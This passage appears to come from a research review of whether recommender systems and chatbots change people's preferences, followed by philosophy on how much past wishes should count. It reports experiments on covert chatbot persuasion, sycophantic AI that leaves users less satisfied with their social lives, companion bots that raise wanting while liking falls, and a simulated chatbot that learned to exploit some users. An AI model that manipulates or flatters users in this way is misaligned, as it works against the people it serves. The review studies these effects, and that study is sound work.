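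Political opinions are harder to classify. Someone who says the government should pay everyone a basic income is expressing both a belief about what the payments would do and a preference about the result, and her survey answer doesn't separate the two. Preferences also differ in depth. In their review of preference change, Kanwal and Tran distinguish momentary wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. A system could change what someone wants for dinner without changing her goals, commitments or values.

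### Why usage records are not enough

Ordinary records can't show whether a customer orders spicy food because she likes it or because the app keeps suggesting it. Looking at her earliest orders doesn't help, because an app with no data on its customers starts with mixed suggestions and narrows them as orders come in. Some customers would then drift towards spicy dishes and others towards mild ones, whether the app was learning their tastes or forming them.

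*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty with political videos. Observational studies often fail to separate how much a video persuades people from the tendency of people who already agree with it to watch it.

Varying the suggestions at random solves this problem, but a trial must also test people's tastes separately at the end. Suppose that for some months the service showed mostly hot dishes to a random half of its new customers and mostly mild ones to the rest, then had everyone choose from the same printed menu. If the suggestions had formed people's tastes, the first group would choose hot dishes more often. Without the printed menu, the trial would show only that people eat more of what they are offered.

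Companies can run such trials on millions of users. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes one at Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, each group saw more of one category, such as television series or unscripted shows, in place of randomly chosen titles from outside it. The researchers ran the trial to check a model they had fitted to ordinary viewing records, using accidental variation in what people were shown. A trial like this can show how recommendations redirect viewing, but showing whether anyone's taste had changed would require a later test without the altered recommendations.

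### Recommendations that change viewing

Critics of YouTube have argued that it radicalises viewers by serving them more of whichever side they already favour. Liu and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 8,883 people, using a copy of YouTube's interface filled with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, each viewer started with an assigned video and then chose up to four more, each from a new set of four recommendations. Either two or three of the four recommendations, depending on the viewer's group, took the same side as the video they had just watched.

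The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their attitudes. Liberals who received them chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than liberals with balanced recommendations, and conservatives chose liberal videos 12 points less often. Nearly all the effects on policy attitudes, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 in one experiment. The fourth experiment, which assigned some people increasingly extreme videos, did not produce substantial polarisation either.

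These results are good evidence against rapid mass radicalisation, but the comparison was mild. A difference of 12 percentage points over four choices is about half a video, and the average session lasted 23 minutes. The assigned opening video made a bigger difference. The attitudes of moderates who started with a conservative video and those who started with a liberal one ended up differing by two or three times the smallest effect the experiments could reliably detect. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from long exposure or on a small, susceptible minority.

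Behaviour can stay changed for weeks without any change in taste. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a Chinese short-video app that tried to get its users to go to bed. For a week in 2022, the app made a randomly chosen group of users more likely to be shown a short clip of a celebrity telling them to go to sleep. This boost applied between 1 and 5 a.m. and stopped once a user had received one clip. In a sample of 200,000 users, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% in the group with the boost. Use remained higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

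Luo and colleagues explain that the app had been showing some users too little celebrity content. The clips revealed that they liked it, and the recommender then supplied more. On this account, only the system's estimate of the users' tastes changed. The records alone leave some doubt, because a clip could also have made someone newly interested in a singer, and the recommender would have responded in the same way. The extra viewing after the campaign is therefore not enough to show that people had come to want something new.

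### Switching a feed on and off

In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed and one ordered by the company's algorithm. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. The main sample was the 4,965 people who finished.

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). For example, 25% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Their party identification and their hostility towards the other side did not change.

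Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Among people who had been using it, those who moved to the chronological feed differed by 0.02 standard deviations from those who kept the algorithm, which is indistinguishable from zero. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists. This likely explains the result, because a chronological feed shows posts from every account a person follows, including the activists they followed while using the algorithm.

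Some of the lasting effect may thus lie in the lists of accounts people follow, and a trial that emptied those lists could show how much remains in the people themselves. But following an activist is a choice and may reflect a real new interest. Also, nobody in this trial switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the evidence for persistence comes from comparing two groups, one of which had chosen the chronological feed before the study began. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded differences, but acknowledge that unrecorded ones, such as a desire for control, could explain part of the asymmetry.

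The asymmetry may explain some earlier null results. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no effect on political attitudes from restoring a chronological feed, removing political ads, or showing fewer reshared posts or fewer posts from like-minded sources. Each of these changes took away something people were already used to.

Researchers have had more success with changes they designed themselves. In one ten-day experiment on X, just over 1,200 people saw more or fewer posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes and hostility to political opponents. Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* reports that polarisation shifted by an amount that would previously have taken at least three years. That comparison describes only the size of the shift and doesn't indicate how long it would last. *The Prosocial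 Ranking Challenge* covers a longer trial, in which 9,386 people used Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. Five alternative ways of ranking posts reduced an index of hostility between the parties. This is a real change in attitude, but a person who feels less hostile to the other party's voters may still want the same policies and the same kind of feed as before.

### One open argument and eight weeks of hints

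Chatbots can change opinions quickly when they argue openly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved people by 8.3 points, and AI systems moved them by about 13.

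The advantage seems to come from the amount of information a chatbot can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. An AI limited to human length and speed did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. A donation costs money, so it is stronger evidence than a rating, but one gift after one conversation doesn't show that the donor has become more charitable.

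Participants in those studies had agreed to a conversation and were then presented with an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion by a chatbot that people were using for their own purposes. They built a general assistant, gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned them to groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against the user's own view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups used an ordinary assistant, and one of them finished with a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

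The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. In votes on a proposed payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments produced a shift of 1 percentage point and the open conversation a shift of 21. The interval around the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on votes could be zero. The 0.034 estimate is more precise because it combines three questions, but its interval also begins at about zero.

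Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference. The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to influence never saw a mention of it. Exposure was this low even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the app, which they did because only a third of the group had seen a mention in the first five weeks. The mentions were also weak. Among people who received a persuasive message because of their assignment, the estimated effect was 0.068, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The assistant also wrote less about basic income, a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one.

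The timing also favoured the open conversation, because people answered the questions immediately after it, whereas a hidden argument might have been weeks old. In a separate test, the same assistant presented social media favourably to people whom the researchers had asked to discuss it. Their attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. If the effect of the open conversation faded at that rate, about 0.22 standard deviations would remain after three weeks, still six times the effect of the hidden arguments.

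#### Do small pushes add up?

Velez and colleagues found no sign that pushes too small to notice accumulate into slow drift. Weekly surveys showed no clear rise. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those who gave it the fewest, yet they moved no further. However, the weekly surveys had standard errors of about 0.02, so a steady rise from zero to 0.034 over eight weeks could easily have gone undetected.

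Whether the effects of repeated mentions accumulate depends on how often the mentions come and how fast each effect fades. Suppose one mention moves opinion by 0.1 standard deviations and half of any shift disappears each week. A mention every four weeks then keeps opinion shifted by about 0.04 on average, close to what the experiment found. A daily mention would shift opinion by about 1 standard deviation if every mention worked equally well, but later ones would probably have less effect because people notice repetition and tire of it. Even with rare mentions, users of the altered assistant were somewhat more likely to say it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

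The experiment is therefore reassuring about a company that quietly instructs its chatbot to promote one policy. It is less informative about influences present every time someone uses a system. A dinner service puts something at the top of its list every evening, and a chatbot's warmth or flattery appears in nearly every reply, whatever the subject.

### Liking a companion and wanting one

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but a person can come to want something more while enjoying it less. If a service records only how much people use it, its data cannot show whether a customer returns because she enjoys it or because she finds it hard to stop.

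Kirk, Davidson and colleagues measured both in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They took Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, and added an adjustable signal to its internal activity that made it act more or less like a friend. Friendlier versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

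After the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people had come to find the friendly versions less engaging and the cold ones more engaging. This is a fairly direct observation of preferences changing over time. A developer who trained a model on first impressions would overestimate how much people would enjoy its friendliness a month later.

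Several measures of wanting were higher with the friendly versions. People reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and the difference grew over the month. Their interest in future AI companionship was also 5.8 points higher, after adjusting for their interest before the trial. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation each, and a month later the friendly versions had no detectable effect on that interest.

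The greater interest in future companionship is the result so far that comes closest to a change in preference caused by a system. The researchers assigned the versions at random and asked participants, before and after the trial, about AI companionship in general, not only about the assistant in the trial. But this result is a stated intention, recorded at the end of a month of daily use. Nobody checked whether these people later sought out AI companions, or whether their interest lasted through a month without one.

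Kirk and colleagues report that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. About a quarter would show this pattern by chance if both trends were pure noise, so the figure is weaker evidence than it appears that wanting separates from liking in individuals. The comparison between versions is more informative. It implies that roughly 25% of people who used a friendly version showed the pattern, against 21% of those who used a cold one, or one additional person for every 23 who used the friendly version instead. When friendly versions used for emotional conversations are compared with cold versions used to discuss politics, the difference is one additional person for every 11. Sadness at parting also rose most in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access, so some of the increase may reflect the end of the study.

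Talking to a friendly chatbot for four weeks had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. People were slightly more cheerful just after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the four weeks.

### Effects on what people expect from others

A chatbot can also change how people judge its alternatives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week trial with 1,364 participants. Some discussed personal problems every other day with a sycophantic AI that affirmed their views, others did so with a neutral or challenging version, and a control group used none of these.

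Compared with users of the neutral version, users of the sycophantic one had a weaker preference for asking friends and family for advice rather than the AI. They were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent about as much time with other people. One possible explanation is that their standard had risen, as it seems to have done among visitors to Chatbot Arena. Someone who has had three weeks of effortless agreement may find a friend less understanding, even if the friend listens as well as before. The difference in satisfaction is small and the measure was exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated.

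In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three versions without being told which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Users may therefore not resist this kind of influence the way they seem to resist a hidden political argument.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of personalisation from that of repeated use. They had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot had no information about some users, access to its earlier conversations with others, and survey answers about the rest. How competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed to users changed mainly with repeated use, whether or not it was personalised. But everybody had five conversations, so there was no randomised control group without them. Answering the same questions five days in a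 row could also have changed some of the answers.

### Small averages and short trials

Different individual effects can produce the same average. The shift of 0.034 standard deviations in the basic-income experiment could mean that everyone moved by that amount, or that one person in 30 moved by a full standard deviation and nobody else moved at all. The second case would increase the variance of the answers by only about 3%, probably too little to detect among the 2,566 people who completed the final survey. In the simulations described earlier, a chatbot learned to exploit 2% of its users. If a real system did the same, its average effect could be close to zero even though a few people changed a great deal.

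The trials were also short, and most of them measured the outcome while people were still using the system or had only just stopped:

| Trial | Time with the system | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, video recommendations | 23 minutes on average | Straight after viewing |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X's feed | About 7 weeks | While still using the assigned feed |
| Velez and colleagues, hidden arguments | 8 weeks | At the end of the 8 weeks |
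| Velez and colleagues, open argument | One conversation | Straight after it |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, sycophantic AI | 3 weeks | At the end of the 3 weeks |
| Kirk and colleagues, daily conversations | 4 weeks | At the end of the 4 weeks |
| Kirk and colleagues, single conversation | One conversation | A month later |

Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which brief conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. But this result concerns beliefs, and a person may keep a corrected belief more easily than a taste that needs regular reinforcement. Multiplying the effect of four weeks also wouldn't give a reliable estimate of the effect of five years. Kirk and colleagues' participants grew less enthusiastic about friendliness as the weeks passed and sadder about parting, so even the direction of the trend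 depends on the measure.

### What a decisive study would measure

A better trial would begin before people had used the system, since the X experiment suggests that removing an algorithm later doesn't undo its effects. It would randomly assign people to different versions, or to none, and follow them for a year or more. Researchers would ask each person the same questions twice before the trial began, to distinguish later change from ordinary inconsistency in their answers.

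The main outcome would be a choice people make outside the system, with something at stake. In the dinner example, every customer would receive a voucher and a printed menu with the dishes in random order, once at the end of the year and again six months after the service had stopped making suggestions. A difference that lasted through those six months would be hard to explain by the order of the list or a passing mood.

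The researchers could also test whether any lasting effect is in the customers or in the recommender. At the end of the year, they would randomly assign customers to return to the app with either the profile it had learned or an empty one. If burger orders stayed high only with the old profile, the change would be mostly in the recommender, as Luo and colleagues believe it was after the sleep campaign. If orders stayed high with the empty profile too, the customers would have changed. On X, the equivalent would be to empty some people's lists of followed accounts.

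Sample size need not be an obstacle. At the precision Velez and colleagues achieved, a trial would need about 5,600 people to finish for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.034 standard deviations, and Netflix has run trials with a thousand times as many. Detecting a small, badly affected minority would take far more people, or repeated periods with and without the system for each person. Keeping people in the trial would be harder, because those who dislike what the system is doing to them may leave first. The researchers would need to keep questioning people who stopped using it.

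Researchers should also ask about more than which dishes people prefer. Someone can want to use an AI companion tonight, intend to use one less, and value her friendships as highly as ever. A study that recorded only the first would misdescribe her. Finally, researchers could show each person her answers from before the trial and ask what she thinks of the difference, because two customers might make identical choices from the printed menu even though one is delighted to have discovered burgers and the other wishes she still preferred Ethiopian food.

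## Does a past wish still count once the person has changed?

A customer who loved Ethiopian food last year now prefers burgers. A good trial could show that her preference has changed and what changed it, but not whether the old preference should still matter to someone choosing on her behalf. Philosophers and economists have worked on that question for decades, mostly using examples of people choosing for themselves.

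### The case for ignoring past wishes

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt imagined that his six-year-old son had decided to celebrate his own fiftieth birthday with a roller-coaster ride. Brandt thought that nobody planning for the son's well-being needed to take this wish into account. Few people would urge the son to ride at fifty if he no longer wanted to, just because he had wanted to at six.

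The example is awkward for the desire-satisfaction theory of well-being, which holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. If all the desires of a lifetime count, so does the boy's. *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (Heathwood, 2006) discusses a version in which a man has wanted all his life to have rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party, but a week before the party his taste changes to easy listening. The theory seems to imply that he should get rock and roll, although he no longer wants it.

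Counting only what he wants now doesn't work either. If he wants pushpin (a simple children's game) today but will want poetry from tomorrow until he dies, giving him pushpin for life would not be good for him. Brandt came to think that no desire theory could handle such cases. Heathwood replies that a desire theory can handle them if it counts a desire only when the person gets what he wants while he still wants it. On this view, the man does best with easy listening at his party and poetry during the years when he wants it. Past desires have no direct weight, though Heathwood adds that they are often decent indicators of what someone wants now.

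Other philosophers reject this repair. Suppose someone wants fame today and becomes famous tomorrow, when he has stopped caring about it. Bruckner's *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being* argues that satisfying a desire the person no longer holds still affects his well-being. That is harder to accept in a case from Dorsey's *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal* (2011). In 2010 a man wants to climb Mount Everest in 2012, but during 2011 he develops an aversion to the idea, and in 2012 somebody forces him to climb it. It is hard to say when the climb could have benefited him, since in 2010 it had not happened and in 2012 he hated it.

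Preference utilitarians, who judge actions by how well they satisfy everyone's preferences, have the same difficulty. In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen outlines three general positions they could take on past preferences and argues that each creates new problems.

Brandt's example is persuasive partly because a six-year-old knows little about being fifty and presumably wants the ride because he expects to enjoy it. It is weaker evidence about the wishes of informed adults, especially when they want something other than enjoyment.

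### Wishes that depend on still being held

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, points out that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. If I want to swim when the moon rises, I probably want to only if I still feel like it then. If the desire has gone by then, nobody has any reason to make me swim. Many desires for pleasures are like this, because fulfilling them after they have gone gives no satisfaction.

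Other desires are unconditional. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train, hearing about her ambitions and strongly wanting her to succeed. He knows the feeling will fade and they will never meet again, but he wants her to succeed even if he has stopped caring by then. Wishes about what happens after one's death are the clearest case, since someone who expects no afterlife can't make such a wish conditional on still having it.

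This distinction settles most cases about what to eat. A customer who asks in November for lamb curry on New Year's Eve normally means that she wants it if she still feels like it. If she has gone off lamb by then, that condition isn't met and her wish lapses. But suppose she gave up meat because she thinks it wrong to kill animals. She may want never to eat it again, even if she one day stops caring about animals, and that wish would not lapse if she did stop caring.

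Parfit uses unconditional desires to argue against the theory that a rational person does whatever is best for her life as a whole, giving equal weight to every part of it. He imagines that for fifty years his two strongest desires are that Venice survive and that he be one of its saviours, and that he pays regularly into a fund to preserve it. Then, with only a few years left to live, he develops a new passion and stops caring about the city. If well-being consists in satisfied desires, and both their strength and duration count, the abandoned desires may outweigh everything he wants now or will want later. The theory would then imply that it is irrational for him to stop paying, although he will never again want to pay.

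A defender of the theory could reply that people may ignore desires they lost by changing their minds about what is worth wanting. Parfit finds this plausible but says it creates a problem about future desires. In an example he borrows from Thomas Nagel, a young man who values risk and spontaneity expects to value security and status in twenty years. If the young man thinks those later values are worthless, he can hardly give them the same weight as his present ones. Parfit concludes that when desires rest on values or ideals, a rational person gives priority to the values or ideals she accepts now.

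A person can also regard a change in her values as a corruption. Parfit mentions poets who make worse and worse selections of their own work as they age. Someone who expects to decline in this way has reason to trust her earlier judgment over her later one because she thinks the earlier one is better, not because it came first.

### The would-be poet

Parfit's most difficult example is his own. Between the ages of 7 and 24 he wanted above all to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later came to want something else. He then lost the desire without deciding that poetry was any less worthwhile. His wish was therefore unconditional, and he can't set it aside as resting on a judgment he now rejects. Does it give him a reason to write poems, when he has no desire to? He thinks most people would find that hard to believe. (Carroll and colleagues adapt the case to an AI assistant that could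 motivate a man to become a poet, a life he would then dislike.)

If the old desire, simply because it is past, gives him no reason to act, then it matters when a person has a desire. A defender of the self-interest theory who accepts this needs another argument for giving future desires the same weight as present ones. The example is therefore a better argument against treating all times alike than for writing poems.

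Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, thinks that past values can sometimes count, and adds a consideration missing from Parfit's case, the sacrifices that the past self made. Blandine wanted for years to be a musician. She gave up time with her friends to practise, and studied hard at school so that she could support herself while she played. Two weeks ago her values suddenly changed, and now she wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place that she would not have been offered without the sacrifices she made for music.

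Pettigrew compares Blandine to Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up many of her own interests to educate her and wanted her to go to university. Most people would think it reasonable for Roshni to let her grandmother's wish tip a close decision. Pettigrew argues that Blandine may give weight to her earlier wishes for the same reason. He also defends a stronger principle, that someone who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by her past selves is obliged to give their preferences some weight.

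An obvious objection is that Roshni's grandmother never gave up her wish, whereas Blandine did. Pettigrew replies that Blandine is like a group of her successive selves, and that none of her earlier selves changed its mind. But a critic who thinks of Blandine as one person will say she was entitled to release herself from her project, just as a living grandmother could have told Roshni to do as she liked. The argument is also narrow, since it gives some support to a long project for which a person sacrificed a great deal, but almost none to an old liking for lamb curry.

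### Binding one's later self

A person who expects to change her mind can try to stop her later self from acting on the new preference. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them beforehand to ignore his pleas. The economist Robert Strotz used this story in a 1956 paper on plans that people abandon even though they have learned nothing new. He wrote that a person can either precommit, by ruling out or penalizing departures from the plan, or choose the best plan that her later selves will follow.

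Parfit explains such reversals by the way people discount the future. Suppose someone can have a reward worth 6 in May or one worth 10 in June, and she divides each reward by one plus the number of months she has to wait. In March the May reward is worth 6/3 = 2 to her and the June reward 10/4 = 2.5, so she plans to wait for June. In May the rewards are worth 6 and 10/2 = 5, so she takes the smaller one. If she had instead halved a reward's value for every month of delay, she would have preferred the May reward both in March (1.5 versus 1.25) and in May (6 versus 5), and her preference would not have reversed.

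The case for precommitment is strong here because the reversal is brief and she can foresee it. Philosophers have also argued that some desires are more a person's own than others. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) builds on Harry Frankfurt's distinction between wanting something and wanting to want it. An addict may want a drug but not want to be someone who wants it. On this account, a friend who refuses to hand over the drug is helping him live as he thinks he should. The account is less useful when the person's view of their desires has also changed, as when a woman who used to be ashamed of her taste for fast food is now happy with it.

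Sometimes a person's behaviour suggests that her values have changed when they haven't. Pettigrew discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always valued facing death without religion, but who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Economists often model temptation as a temporary change of preference. On that model, only Bill's past values could count against calling the priest. Pettigrew thinks it more likely that Bill still holds his old values and that fear is making it harder for him to act on them. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, an atheist who converts after seeing Michelangelo's *Pietà* at the Vatican and is fatally injured on her way home. When she asks for a priest, hardly anyone would appeal to her years of atheism. But a record of what Bill and Brenda had said over their lives, followed by one request for a priest, could look the same for both.

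Parfit holds that a person of sound mind can normally release others from a promise they made to her, whatever the promise said. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order to the contrary, and then orders a retreat, they should retreat. But a friend who has promised never to give a smoker cigarettes may refuse when the smoker begs for them, because addiction clouds the smoker's judgment.

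In another of Parfit's examples, the person's judgment is unimpaired. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit large estates in several years, and he means to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. In middle age he does ask. Parfit thinks she could reasonably consider herself still bound, but only if she sees the middle-aged man as having replaced the earlier self she made the promise to, since the only person who could release her would then no longer exist.

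Many people do talk about change in this way, but it would make a dangerous general rule, because anyone who preferred the old instruction could claim that the person now objecting to it is somebody else. Parfit grants that no fixed criteria determine when a new self begins, and that people can use such language insincerely.

### A directive written before dementia

Hospitals face this problem with advance directives, in which people state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a hard case based on a medical student's description of a woman with Alzheimer's disease, whom the student called Margo. She read mystery novels, although her place in the book jumped from day to day, and she painted much the same picture in every art class. The student thought she was one of the happiest people he had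 known. Dworkin asked readers to suppose that years earlier, while fully competent, Margo had signed a document asking doctors not to treat any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. If she then caught pneumonia, should they give her antibiotics?

Dworkin argued that respect for Margo's autonomy favours following the document. He thought autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own values. Margo can no longer do that, so in his view her present contentment doesn't revoke what she decided when she could. He also distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying an afternoon of painting, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. He argued that a person can have a critical interest in her life not ending in severe dementia, even after she has forgotten she ever cared about it.

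Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, replied in 1995 that many people do not think of their lives as a story whose ending they must protect. People who write directives may also have mistaken ideas about what dementia is like, and nobody has to inform them, whereas a doctor must inform a patient who refuses treatment when it is offered. Margo enjoys her life, and withholding the antibiotics would take it from her for the sake of a conviction she no longer has. Dresser also suggested that dementia may leave too little psychological connection for the earlier woman to have authority over the later one. Parfit likewise thinks it plausible that a commitment weakens as these connections do.

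Margo wrote the document so that it would apply after she had changed, so the distinction between conditional and unconditional wishes doesn't resolve the dispute. She never reconsidered her decision and rejected it, so for Dworkin it still stands. But she also had no chance to correct it once she knew what the illness was like, which supports Dresser. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska has defended a position between the two. She argues that many patients who can no longer plan their lives can still value things, not merely desire them, and that what they value now should carry weight.

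Dresser's objection seems strongest when following the directive would deprive a patient of a life she enjoys. It is weaker when the directive refuses a treatment that the patient finds frightening or painful, since refusing it then serves both her old and new interests. Either way, Margo's case offers little support for holding competent people to their old wishes, because Dworkin's argument depends on her having lost the capacity to decide, whereas a customer who has come to like burgers can say so.

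### Decisions that change the person who decides

Some choices predictably change the values a person will later use to judge them. In a 2006 paper on "big decisions", the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become boring, as his friends had when they became parents. He eventually had a child, became boring in the same way, and was happy. Ullmann-Margalit called the person who decides the Old Person and the one who lives with the result the New Person. Each can judge the decision by his own values, and she saw no neutral way to choose between them. She also observed that people often drift into such changes by small steps, without facing a decision. A taste that shifts one suggested dinner at a time is much more like this drift than like deciding to have a child.

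L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), added that people often can't know beforehand what the new life will be like for them. Someone who has never had a child can't properly imagine how she would value having one, so she can't assign the outcome a score in the usual way. Paul suggested she could instead ask whether she wants to discover who she would become. That may help her choose for herself, but it gives little guidance to someone choosing for her.

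Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who would prefer to be single if she married and would prefer to be married if she stayed single. In his view, she should compare how she would feel about each life while leading it. Suppose that as a wife she would score married life at 4 and single life at 6, while as a single woman she would score single life at 3 and married life at 8. Only the 4 and the 3 are scores for the life she would be leading at the time, so she should marry, although she will wish she hadn't. Neither her present opinion of the two lives nor her past wishes count in this comparison.

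### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew's own proposal lets every self have a say. He treats a person as a group whose members are her past, present and future selves. She uses her present beliefs about what is likely to happen, because those already take account of what she used to believe. Her values need combining, and for this he uses a weighted average. When she is certain what each option would lead to, its value is

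value = w_past × U_past + w_present × U_present + w_future × U_future,

where each U is the score that one self gives the outcome and the weights add up to 1. When she is uncertain, she works out this average for each possible outcome and multiplies it by the outcome's probability.

Suppose a woman put herself on a strict diet last year and now wants to relax it. Her past self scores keeping the diet at 10, her present self at 2 and her future self at 6. They score relaxing it at 0, 7 and 5. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, keeping the diet has a weighted score of 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.8.

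| | Past self | Present self | Future self | Weights 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | Weights 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the strict diet | 10 | 2 | 6 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Relax it | 0 | 7 | 5 | 5.0 | 4.3 |

Moving a tenth of the total weight from the present to the past reverses the answer. If the future's weight stays at 0.3, the diet scores higher whenever the past's weight is above about 0.21. If the past has no weight, relaxing scores higher whenever the present has more than a sixth of the total.

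The result also depends on measuring all the scores on the same scale, as with Bob's scores for conspiracy theories. If last year's enthusiasm led the woman to use numbers twice as large as she would use today, the 10 should be a 5. With weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the diet then scores 4.1 and loses to relaxing, which scores 4.3.

A choice can also determine which future self evaluates it. In Pettigrew's example, Aneri is deciding whether to become a police officer or a conservation officer. She now scores the police job at 3 and the conservation job at 5. Conservation work would leave its score at 5, but police work would teach her to value conformity, and she would then score the police job at 10. If she ignores her past selves, the police job wins when she gives her present self less than 5/7 of the weight and her future self the rest. If police work didn't change her values, she would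 always score it at 3 and it would lose under any weighting, so her only reason to join the police is that joining would change what she wants. That may be acceptable when Aneri makes the choice, but it is more troubling when someone who would profit from the change makes it.

Pettigrew doesn't supply a correct set of weights, and he doubts that rationality imposes many limits on them. He rejects a requirement to weight all selves equally, since that could alienate a person from her own decisions. He suggests giving more weight to selves who share her memories, beliefs and values, or whose sacrifices benefit her. These are sensible considerations, but they are not precise enough to decide between 0.2 and 0.3. The sum is most useful for showing how much depends on that choice. A company that picked the weights for its users would be deciding how much their changes of mind count.

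### Sour grapes

A current preference can be suspect because of how it arose. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He called this adaptive preference formation, a process people neither choose nor notice, by which they stop wanting what they can't have. Suppose both Ethiopian restaurants near the customer close, and a few months later she says she never cared much for Ethiopian food. Her earlier preference may then be a better guide to what would please her than her present one.

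Elster distinguished this process from learning and from deliberately shaping one's own desires. One sign of adaptation is that the preference reverses when the option returns. If a new Ethiopian restaurant opens and she goes every week, she had probably adapted to its absence, but if she still prefers burgers after comparing the two cuisines, she has probably learned something about her tastes. The political stakes are higher when people in poverty or under oppression say they are content with very little. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have argued that their contentment is a poor measure of how well they are doing.

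However, adapting to one's circumstances can be reasonable. A runner who permanently injures her knee and comes to love swimming has not deceived herself, and continuing to long to run would do her no good. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has criticised the habit of dismissing what disabled people say about their own well-being as mere adaptation. Overruling them because of what they used to want would ignore what they have learned from living their lives.

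Desire theories have trouble explaining why it should ever be worse to adapt a desire to the world than to satisfy it. Yu says these theories seem to imply that a person should be neutral between satisfying a desire she has and replacing it with an equally strong one that she then satisfies. Yu argues that desire theorists can avoid this implication by appealing to hidden desires. Other philosophers accept it and hold that adapting one's desires to the world is as prudent as changing the world to satisfy them.

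If they are right, the runner loses nothing by replacing one desire with another. But the same reasoning would seem to excuse a dinner service that replaced a customer's love of Ethiopian food with an equal love of burgers. Many people would object that the runner adjusted to an injury, whereas the service chose to change the customer. That objection is about how the service treated her, and she could make it even if she were now just as well off, so it doesn't show that her old preference should decide what she eats tonight.

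### A recorded wish as a standing instruction

Most entries in a customer's record, such as her old orders for lamb curry, were never instructions. Even a wish about the future usually lapses when she stops having it, so respect for her earlier self does not justify a service that keeps offering her lamb curry after she has given up meat.

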